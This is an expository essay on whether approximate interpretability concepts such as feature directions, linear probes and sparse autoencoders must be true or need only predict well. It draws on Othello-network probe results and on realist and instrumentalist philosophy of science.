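# Must approximate interpretability concepts be true, or is it enough that they predict?

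## Feature directions and the ways in which they are approximate

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by its inner workings. A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next word or word fragment. Training sets the many numerical weights that govern these steps, and no engineer writes them by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network arrives at an output. They do this with a few concepts. The most common is the feature, which *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), in line with most current work, defines as a direction in the network's activation space that encodes an interpretable concept.

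Researchers know that describing features as directions is inexact, but they still use this description to detect what a network represents and to change what it does. It is disputed whether justifying this use requires evidence that the description is at least approximately true of the network, or whether successful predictions and interventions are enough. Philosophers of science have long argued over the same question about theories of things that nobody can observe directly.

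### Activations and directions

At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for the input it is processing. An activation with two entries would be a point on a sheet of paper, and one with three would be a point in a room. Real activations often have thousands of entries, but the geometry works the same way. A direction is an arrow in this space, also given by a list of numbers. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, called the dot product, is the readout for that direction.

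The idea that such arrows carry meaning came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the arrow from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the arrow from "man" to "woman", as if one direction represented gender. The pattern was only partial from the start. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one well-known set of embeddings solved 75 percent of such word analogies on one test and fewer than 30 percent on a larger one.

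*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general formula. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, since it can take many layers to establish that a sentence is sarcastic. Only the step from strengths to activation is a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues expected this format because a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

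In this literature, "feature" sometimes means a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and sometimes the thing inside the network that represents the property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use terms from the philosophy of mind to distinguish the two: the property is the content of a representation, and the thing inside the network is its vehicle. It helps to use "feature" for the property and "feature direction" for the vector that represents it.

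### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to look for a feature direction is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of each activation is high for one label and low for the other. The result depends a good deal on how the researcher describes the concept. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, trained probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network does not store the board linearly.

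A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the activation, or subtracts from it, rather than just reading it, to see how the model's output changes. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model mentioned the bridge more often in its answers.

A probe's direction and a steering direction can differ. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, pointed out that people had used "linear representation" in at least three senses (parallel differences between words, success of a linear probe, existence of a steering vector) and that nothing obvious connects them. He and his colleagues proved that the three coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, but Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only a network's last layer. Garg, Kleinberg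 and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a feature linearly represented if the network adds a fixed vector for it, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum recovers its strength. The weights can differ from the vector. For example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" may point in similar directions, and a probe for "cat" will still work perfectly as long as its weights are perpendicular to the "happy" vector. Linear access also requires a layer to have more dimensions. If up to *k* features are active at once, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to *k* when any decoding method is allowed, and nearly as fast as the square of *k* when decoding has to be linear.

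A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions, with many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Its first half computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary, and its second half multiplies the directions by their strengths, adds them up and adds a constant. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, training balances two demands: the rebuilt activation should be close to the original, and only a few strengths should differ from zero for any one input. The picture that results is this:

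activation = sum of (feature strength × direction) + constant + error

The error is defined as whatever the sum and the constant fail to rebuild, so the equation holds for any dictionary, even one made of random directions. The fact that it holds is therefore no evidence for the feature picture. Supporting that picture requires evidence that the error is small, that few directions are active at a time, and that the directions stand for something.

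### The weak and the strong hypothesis

All of these methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, in the wording that Elhage and colleagues made popular. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak reading, on which some or many of the features that a network uses are directions, from a strong reading, on which all or nearly all of them are.

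Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative, and he argued that evidence for the weak form does not support the strong one. Researchers had found many directions with a clear meaning, but they had searched with tools that find directions, so little can be inferred about how typical these successes are. The difference matters in practice because a plan to list every feature of a model and check each one for danger makes sense only if the strong form holds. In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong form wrong. He also conceded that his evidence for the weak form was little more than that one can often find examples.

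Lee and colleagues complain that the weak form has the opposite defect, that it is very hard to refute. If a network does not store a particular concept as a direction, a defender can answer that this concept was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", up from two in 2022. A large share of the papers they classified use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. They propose stating the claim for one network, layer, feature and data set at a time, with an explicit tolerance for error.

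### Three features in two dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few of its features are active at the same time, a network can use these directions to store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that the presence of one feature shifts the readout of others.

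The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Three arrows of length 1, starting at the same point and 120 degrees apart, can represent the features. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. Elhage and colleagues found that this arrangement is the best one for three equally important features that are seldom active.

Suppose the first feature is active with strength 1 and the other two are absent. The activation is then the first arrow, and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0. If strengths are never negative, a ReLU, which is a common component of neural networks, can correct this by setting every negative readout to 0. The readouts are then 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. The same method works for any other strength, and for either of the other features on its own.

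Now suppose the first two features are active together, each with strength 1. Their readouts each start at 1 and lose 0.5 to interference from the other feature. The third readout receives −0.5 from each of them, which makes it −1, and the cut-off raises it to 0. The description now has the right features present but at half their true strength, and other combinations give worse results.

| True strengths | Readouts | After cutting off negatives | Result |
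|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | exact |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | both halved |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | weaker feature lost |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | everything lost |

A single description can be exact on some inputs and wrong on others, so its overall accuracy depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If each feature is active in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 5 percent of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, and the readouts err only on those. If each feature is active half the time, the share rises to 57 percent, even though the network and the feature directions are the same.

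In every row of the table, the activation is still the sum of strengths times directions, because we built the example that way. When two features are active, the error comes from reading out the strengths with a weighted sum and cut-off. A decoder that searches for at most two positive strengths that add up to the given activation would recover 1, 1, 0 without error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features that only a non-linear decoder can recover well enough. When all three features are active, no decoder can recover the strengths, because the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input.

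The example is simpler than any real network, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their toy models' geometry carries over to real networks. Researchers can also read the directions straight from a toy model. In a trained language model, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, they first have to guess which properties of the text the activations track and then estimate the directions, so estimation errors add to the interference.

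### Where the approximation comes in

Interference, then, is one source of error, and it would remain even if researchers knew every direction perfectly.

Reconstruction error is another source of approximation, and it can be larger than the usual score indicates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. But nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. They failed to explain 33.0 percent of the variance outside that direction, which the paper treats as the content. Across the models in the study, standard SAEs left between 12 and 33 percent of this remaining variance unexplained.

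The contents of an SAE's error matter as much as its size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that a significant portion consists of ordinary feature directions that the SAE has not yet learned. Chris Olah made a similar informal argument in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An SAE with 13 million features had directions for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model evidently also had information about individual coffee shops there. If unlearned feature directions account for all of the error, a larger dictionary will shrink it, and the description of the model in terms of features still holds. But no dictionary will remove any part of the error that lacks this structure.

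Some features also need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving an activation along such a circle changes the output predictably. Olah agreed and said the original definition had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as the formula requires. He thought the second was much more important. A flat circle is compatible with that second claim, though features that curve in more complicated ways may not be.

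Finally, the meaning of a direction can depend on context, so a direction that means "factual" at the start of a conversation may not mean it twenty messages later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 model to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, the false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones. Because the probe might have picked up the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, they trained a new probe that had to work on opposite day as well. The new probe remained reliable on general science questions, but in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, its readouts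 for questions on that topic still reversed.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who disagree about feature directions are often answering different questions. One claim in the worked example, for instance, is that the readouts after the cut-off equal the strengths of the features.

This claim is truth-apt, meaning that it can be true or false, because the readouts and the strengths are both definite numbers. "Neural networks represent concepts as directions" is less clearly truth-apt unless someone specifies the network, the layer and the concepts. Some philosophers would add that talk of features may be a way of organizing results that asserts nothing about what is inside the network.

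The claim is true when restricted to inputs with at most one active feature, but the table shows that it is false as a claim about all inputs.

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether someone is justified in relying on it for a given purpose. Someone whose inputs hardly ever contain two active features has good grounds to rely on the readouts, even if they know the general claim is false. A claim can also be true before anyone has collected the evidence needed to justify acting on it.

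One can also ask whether the idea is worth spending time and money on. The standard here is lower. Olah's remark, in the same set of notes, that imperfect theories can still be productive addresses this question, as does Smith's view that SAEs could be a useful line of research even if the strong hypothesis is false. Neither remark is a reason to believe that the hypothesis is true or to stake a safety decision on it. In practice, researchers don't always separate whether an idea is worth pursuing from whether it is true. Smith recalls that when SAEs began to turn up striking and interpretable features, many researchers thought this validated the picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The results did show that the picture was worth pursuing. Much of the disagreement between realists and their opponents is about how far the results also bear on its truth.

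### Three grades of predictive success

"It predicts" is just as much in need of sorting out, because a description can predict well in one respect and badly in another. There are three grades:

- correct prediction on new inputs of the same kind as those that researchers used to find the direction;
- correct prediction on inputs of a different kind;
- correct prediction of what happens when someone intervenes on the activation.

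The factuality probe illustrates all of them. Lampinen and colleagues held back a tenth of their questions when they trained it, and in an empty conversation their first probe cleanly separated true from false answers to those questions. It succeeded on new inputs of the same kind, but failed when the opposite-day prompt changed the kind of input. The researchers also steered the model along such directions and found that the same push could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a prediction of the effect made at one point could fail at another.

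Predicting the effects of interventions needs its own evidence because a network may hold information that it does not use. A probe shows that a concept can be decoded from the activation, but not that later layers use the direction it found. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise argues that a claim such as "this component implements this step" needs causal evidence. The grades do not form a strict order, however. A steering vector may have the expected effect on familiar prompts and a different one on unfamiliar prompts, so a report of a successful intervention should also state the range of inputs on which it succeeded.

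### Four positions

Realists about feature directions hold that science aims at the truth about what it cannot directly observe, and that researchers are justified in using the concept only to the extent that they have evidence it is approximately true of the network. Instrumentalists hold that a concept needs no justification beyond what it lets us predict and do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this attitude pragmatism and finds it implicit whenever researchers ask only whether a feature can steer behaviour. Defenders of justified idealization accept that the description is false but deliberately keep it, as physicists keep the frictionless plane, provided the falsehood helps to explain or predict. A fourth view uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns, which *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies to mechanistic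 interpretability. On this view, a regularity is really there in the data if it allows a shorter description and reliable prediction, whether or not it matches any single part of the underlying machinery.

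## The realist case: approximate claims can be tested for truth

Realism about feature directions works only if a claim that everyone knows is inexact can still be true or false, and if successful prediction counts as evidence that the claim is close to the truth.

### How an inexact claim can be true

"The Earth is a sphere" is false, because the planet bulges at the equator. But the distance from the Earth's centre to any point on its surface is within half a percent of the average, and this is what people usually mean when they call "The Earth is a sphere" approximately true. This more precise claim specifies a measure (distance from the centre) and a tolerance (half a percent), so a surveyor could refute it if it were false.

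A claim can also be true of only part of its subject. Newton's law relating force to acceleration is very nearly true for bodies moving much slower than light but fails for faster ones. Rowbottom (2022), in *Can Meaningless Statements Be Approximately True?*, points out that realists always mean approximate truth relative to a domain. When they call general relativity approximately true, they compare it only with the truth about its own subject. The readouts in the example with three features and two dimensions fit this pattern, since they are exact for inputs with one active feature and often wrong for the rest.

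Rowbottom also thinks realists can accept that much of our scientific language is neither true nor false. Realism is usually taken to require that nearly all of it be one or the other, including what scientists say about things nobody can observe. He suspects that "spin" makes no literal sense when applied to electrons, because physicists deny that the electron is really spinning, but "Electrons have charge and mass and spin" can still be largely right. Interpretability researchers often use similar language, such as when they write about making a network "believe" something. A realist can treat "believe" as loose talk and defend only the claim about activations.

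### The missing general measure

Philosophers have not agreed on a general measure of closeness to the truth. Karl Popper wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is a better approximation than Newton's (quoted in Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*). He proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and does better than B on at least one of these counts.

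In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Suppose A is false, so it has some false consequence *f*. If A also has a true consequence *t* that B lacks, then A implies "*t* and *f*", which is false, and B does not imply it. So A has a false consequence that B lacks. If instead B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks, then B implies "*g* or not *f*", which is true because *f* is false. A cannot imply this, because A implies *f* and would then have to imply *g* as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks. If Newton's and Einstein's theories are both false, Popper's definition cannot compare them, although he introduced it to make such comparisons.

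Tichý and others turned to counting errors, and Miller objected that the count depends on the language. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says cold, rainy and windy, and another says cold, dry and still. The first makes one mistake and the second makes three. The same weather can also be described with the words "hot", "Minnesotan" (hot if rainy, cold if dry) and "Arizonan" (hot if windy, cold if still). In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, so the first forecast is wrong on all three counts, while the second is wrong only about the heat. *O jazykovej závislosti niektorých ocenení pravdeblízkosti*, a Slovak paper on this dispute, maintains that a change of language cannot alter which forecast is closer to the truth, but philosophers still disagree about how to rule out such a change.

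The realist can reply that researchers can check whether a thermometer is accurate to within a degree without having a scale for ranking all theories. Similarly, claims about feature directions concern readouts, labels and errors, all of which researchers can measure. But this reply doesn't explain what it would mean for the linear picture as a whole to be close to the truth, so a realist who accepts it has to argue for one claim at a time.

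### A definition with a tolerance

Lee and colleagues recommend working in this way for reasons unrelated to Popper's difficulties. Evidence about one feature is weak evidence about another, even when both have the same name. For example, one team studying "gender" tested whether a vector leads from "king" to "queen", while another found a direction for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Networks also change. Physicists can spend decades gathering evidence for a hypothesis about the same universe, but each new language model has a new activation space. Lee and colleagues also considered statistical tests and found them too weak. Such a test may rule out that activations follow a particular random distribution without establishing that they represent features as directions.

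Their own definition fixes a model, a place in the model, a feature, a distribution of inputs, a way of scoring errors and a tolerance, ε. It then separates the forming of a representation from its use. The model has formed a linear representation of the feature if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

average error of (*W* × activation + *b*) as a guess at the feature ≤ ε

If the feature is a label and every wrong label counts as one error, the average error is 1 minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires an accuracy of at least 95 percent. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation changes the output in the way a corresponding change in the feature should.

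Each such claim is about a specific feature, so it can be shown to be false. Lee and colleagues want this from a scientific hypothesis and find it missing in the weak form. They also work out what would follow if a claim failed. A theorem that assumes linear representation would no longer apply to that model, layer and feature. The results of experiments that only used linear tools would still stand, but there would be less reason to prefer those tools, especially if nobody had tried non-linear ones.

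The condition for formation requires only that suitable weights exist. A probe that performs poorly is therefore strong evidence against the claim but doesn't disprove it, since training may have missed better weights. The condition for use is less exact because it sets no tolerance of its own for how closely the output must match.

### The Othello network

The Othello results of 2022 and 2023 show how the definition can be applied. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs turns them over. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network on lists of legal moves, only to predict a legal next move. The training data included no explicit description of the board. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, recovered the position of the discs from the network's activations with high accuracy,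 while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels. Instead of sorting squares into black, white and empty, their probes sorted them into "mine", "yours" and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. They tested the probes on 1,000 games held back from training. The network has eight layers (Lee and colleagues give seven), and the paper reports accuracy, in percent, at eight points numbered from 0 to 7:

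| Point | Linear probe: black, white or empty | Non-linear probe: black, white or empty | Linear probe: "mine", "yours" or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With ε = 0.05, the claim that the network linearly represents black and white is false at every point. The claim that it linearly represents "mine" and "yours" is false at points 0 and 1, where the probes were wrong about 9.1 and 5.2 percent of the squares, and true from point 2 onwards.

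Even 75 percent overstates how well the black-and-white probes work. Over a whole game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the others at random would score about 73 percent. Always choosing the most common state for each square at each move, without using the network, scored 61.8 percent.

The two sets of labels are closely related, since black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves. If the network has one direction for "mine", a black disc is represented along it on one move and against it on the next, so no single weighted sum of the network's activations can pick out black throughout the game. A non-linear probe can recover the colour from "mine" and whose turn it is, which would explain why the non-linear probes did so well with the old labels.

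This has the same structure as Miller's weather example, in which each new word combines two old ones. Here, too, a researcher's choice of words determines whether a simple description is accurate. But once the researcher has stated a claim in particular words, its truth depends on the activations. A linear probe on this network will score high for "mine" and low for "black", no matter who runs the test.

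The evidence so far concerns only whether the network forms a representation. To test whether the network uses it, Nanda and colleagues added a direction to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.10 errors with the intervention and 2.72 without it. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, average errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

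A network can pass the probing test and fail the intervention test. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear board representations in networks of one, four and eight layers, with similar probe accuracy at the same layer. But interventions showed that the one-layer network did not use this information to choose its moves, while a four-layer network did.

Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the last move had turned over. Subtracting it reduced the errors only from 1.686 to 0.486. We can't tell whether this counts as "the corresponding change" under the definition by Lee and colleagues until someone adds a tolerance for use.

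The board representation does not explain everything the network does, either. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes settled on the legal moves before the layer at which the probes could read the whole board correctly, and did so more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are left. Interventions on the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average. The claim that the network finds its moves from its board representation is thus partly true, and it covers less of the network's behaviour as the game goes on.

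*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also returned to the broader claim. It tested several language models with a method meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier work, and found that they predicted the next move well after training on large numbers of games. The hypothesis in its title is that models trained on Othello moves can acquire a relevant model of the Othello world. The words "can" and "relevant" make this hard to refute, much as "some" does for the weak linear representation hypothesis. The claims in the table are much easier to refute.

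### Who chooses the tolerance?

The verdicts above depend on setting ε = 0.05, and a critic may object that the choice of ε determines the verdict. With ε = 0.3, the claim about black and white becomes true at every point but the first, and with ε = 0.001, the claim about "mine" and "yours" becomes false everywhere.

The choice of tolerance (ε) makes little difference for the two claims at point 4, where the errors are 25 percent and 1 percent, because any ε from 0.01 to just under 0.25 gives the same two verdicts. The objection is stronger at point 1, where the error is 5.2 percent. The claim about "mine" and "yours" fails there with ε = 0.05 and passes with ε = 0.06, so a paper that reported only "true" or "false" would mislead its readers. A paper can avoid this by reporting the error itself.

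The realist can also answer more generally that "accurate to within 5 percent" and "accurate to within 6 percent" are different claims. Whoever chooses ε decides which claim to test, but not whether it passes. Some comparisons don't need an ε. The lowest score for "mine" and "yours" is higher than the highest linear score for black and white, so the "mine" and "yours" description is more accurate at every point.

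In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who are realists, accept that this choice reflects human purposes. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. For example, a probe scored on three-way accuracy gets credit for easy empty squares. A different measure, or games between skilled players instead of random legal moves, might give different figures. The critic is therefore right that calling the linear picture "approximately true" has no definite content until someone supplies these details. Rowbottom similarly complains that Stathis Psillos, a leading scientific realist, has never specified where approximate truth ends and falsehood begins.

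Another worry remains whatever value of ε we choose. The condition for formation requires only correct guesses on inputs of a given kind. The claim goes beyond the evidence, since it covers all such inputs and Nanda and colleagues tested 1,000 games, but an instrumentalist could readily accept it. Realists also want to say that the direction is a real part of how the network computes, and they need an argument that the correct guesses support this further claim.

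### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1975. In his words, as Dyck (2023) quotes them in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy*, "realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the steps roughly as follows:

1. Scientific theories are very successful at predicting new phenomena.
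2. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. An explanation on which the success was to be expected is better than one on which it is a coincidence.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit are real, or close to something real.

The first premise concerns new phenomena because anyone can adjust a theory until it fits what is already known. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune near that spot. If Newton's mechanics had been wildly wrong about how the planets attract one another, this would have been astonishing luck. But Le Verrier also relied on a false rule about the spacing of the planets. A successful prediction supports the assumptions behind it taken together, and it can be hard to tell which of them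 were responsible for the success.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Some critics point to theories that were successful but false, such as the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Others, following Bas van Fraassen, say that success needs no such explanation, because scientists discard the theories that fail and so only successful ones are left. Realists answer that this explains why we have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, a strict qualifying system explains why everyone in a tennis final plays well, but explaining why a given finalist plays well requires mentioning something about her game, such as her serve.

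The same reply applies to neural networks. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, which explains how a good network came about but not what about the finished network makes it predict well.

### The argument applied to networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be "ontic", meaning that the entities in it must be real as far as we know. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, the explanation gives a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. An explanation that uses a convenient fiction may still help people predict things, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would classify it as a different kind of explanation, which aims to make things intelligible to the reader.

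A network does not come with a list of its features, so it is hard to see how to check whether a feature is real. Realists respond by using the no-miracles argument twice.

They first treat the network itself as if it were a theory. It is a compact product of past data, and it predicts new data very well. They argue that this success would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded even roughly to the structure of the world that produced the data. They conclude that a successful network contains real representations, and that there is a fact of the matter about how it gets from input to output. They call an ideal account of this process the network's "ur-explanation".

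Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to the explanation that a researcher proposes. This explanation has to predict the activations at each layer as well as the network's outputs, since two quite different procedures can give the same outputs. The activations also have to pass three tests taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. They must carry information about the property, the network must use this information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by changing them. It would again be a miracle, they argue, if an explanation that met all these conditions did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

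The Othello directions do well on Harding's tests. The probes show that the information is there, and the interventions show that the network uses it and that researchers can make it treat one player's disc as the other's. But the probes predict the board from the activations, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an explanation that predicts the activations. A direction could predict the board very well and still account for only a small part of what the layer contains. Sparse autoencoders try to rebuild the whole activation but also leave part of it unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some published explanations fit poorly layer by layer, and that substituting them for part of the network noticeably changes its performance. They cite an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) as one that does fit.

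If the first half of the argument works, it shows that a successful network has features of some kind, but not that these features are directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they make no commitment to the linear picture behind sparse autoencoders. A realist about directions therefore has to rely on the second half, which rests on the measured success of particular explanations.

Some defenders of the no-miracles argument for AI now question whether networks contain representations in the full sense. The talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* raised two doubts about a version of the argument that its speaker had earlier defended as at least as plausible as the traditional no-miracles argument. It proposed a new version built on a weaker notion called "quasi-representation".

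### The charge of circularity

The third premise of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Scientists use this reasoning to infer that electrons or viruses exist. Realists hold that it tends to lead to approximately true beliefs, but their opponents doubt this when the things inferred can't be observed. The no-miracles argument is itself such an inference. Lyons (2015), in *Scientific Realism*, describes realism as an overarching empirical hypothesis about scientific theories, which realists justify by saying that it best explains the theories' success. Opponents who distrust this reasoning about electrons therefore have no reason to accept it as support for realism.

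Psillos and others reply that an argument which includes its conclusion among its premises proves nothing, but that the no-miracles argument is circular in a different way. It uses inference to the best explanation, but none of its premises states that this rule is reliable. Something similar is hard to avoid elsewhere, because any defence of logic has to use logic. This reply defends someone who already trusts the rule against the charge of incoherence. However, it gives a sceptic no reason to start trusting the rule, and people could defend bad rules in the same way.

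Physicists cannot check an inference about electrons against an independent record of what electrons are really like. Interpretability researchers can make this kind of check by building small networks whose features they know in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did in their work on superposition, and then seeing whether the explanation that best accounts for a network's behaviour is correct. These checks do not assume that inference to the best explanation is reliable. The realist still has to extrapolate from small networks to large language models, where a method that passes the checks may not work.

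### The charge of ignoring base rates

Colin Howson raised a different objection in 2000, and P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender took it up in 2004, as Worrall recounts in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*. Even if true theories usually succeed and false ones seldom do, it does not follow that a successful theory is probably true, because this also depends on how common true theories are to begin with.

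If 90 percent of approximately true explanations of networks pass a test and 10 percent of the others do, most of the explanations that pass may still not be approximately true. For example, if only 20 of 1,000 proposed explanations are approximately true, 18 of them will pass, along with 98 of the other 980. Fewer than one in six of the 116 that pass are then approximately true. Someone who looks only at the two pass rates will think the test far more informative than it is.

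Realists have answered in several ways. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge treats a theory as if it were drawn at random from a population, which is not how scientists arrive at theories. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, so the share of all theories that are true is irrelevant. These replies make the 20-in-1,000 example less relevant, but they do not supply a better number, and a sceptic will also dispute how many well-established theories are true. Psillos has pointed to cases where it is legitimate to ignore base rates, but Dyck finds this defence inadequate.

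Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have a more constructive reply, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. We cannot count the true theories directly, but we can count the successful ones, which gives us evidence about the base rate of true theories. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 explanations pass the test, and that approximately true explanations still pass 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. Then 250 explanations must be approximately true, because 225 of these and 75 of the other 750 pass, which makes 300. Three out of four successful explanations are therefore approximately true, even though most explanations fail the test.

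The result depends heavily on how often false explanations pass. If 25 percent of them pass, rather than 10 percent, the same 300 passes imply that only about 77 of the 1,000 explanations are approximately true. Fewer than one in four of the explanations that pass would then be approximately true.

Interpretability researchers can test for some of the ways a false explanation might succeed. Nanda and colleagues ran a linear probe on a copy of the Othello network with random weights, and it classified about 34 to 37 percent of the squares correctly. This rules out the possibility that the probe's success on the trained network came entirely from the probe itself. The probe could still be detecting something else in the trained network that merely correlates with the feature.

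One also cannot infer the overall success rate from published papers, because researchers tend to try the features they expect to find. Success also varies with the kind of feature. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on how language models represent relations. Relations whose members often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, tended to have a linear form. For rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive, Merullo and colleagues did not find one. A realist who infers from a successful probe that a direction is real should therefore use the success rate for the kind of feature being probed, which nobody has yet measured for most kinds.

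## The instrumentalist case: success is warrant enough

Unlike realists, instrumentalists do not infer a description's truth from its success, so they do not need to know how often successful descriptions are true. The most influential defence of stopping at success is constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* in 1980.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

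Van Fraassen defines constructive empiricism as the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories and that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, 2008). A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including events that nobody observes. So even a constructive empiricist who accepts a theory believes more than the evidence strictly shows.

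A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons in this sense believes what it implies about tracks in cloud chambers and readings on meters. She also thinks in its terms and uses it to plan experiments, but she leaves open whether electrons exist. Older instrumentalists went further and held that sentences about electrons are tools for calculation, neither true nor false. Van Fraassen thought such sentences are true or false and should be read literally, but he denied that good science requires an opinion on whether they are true.

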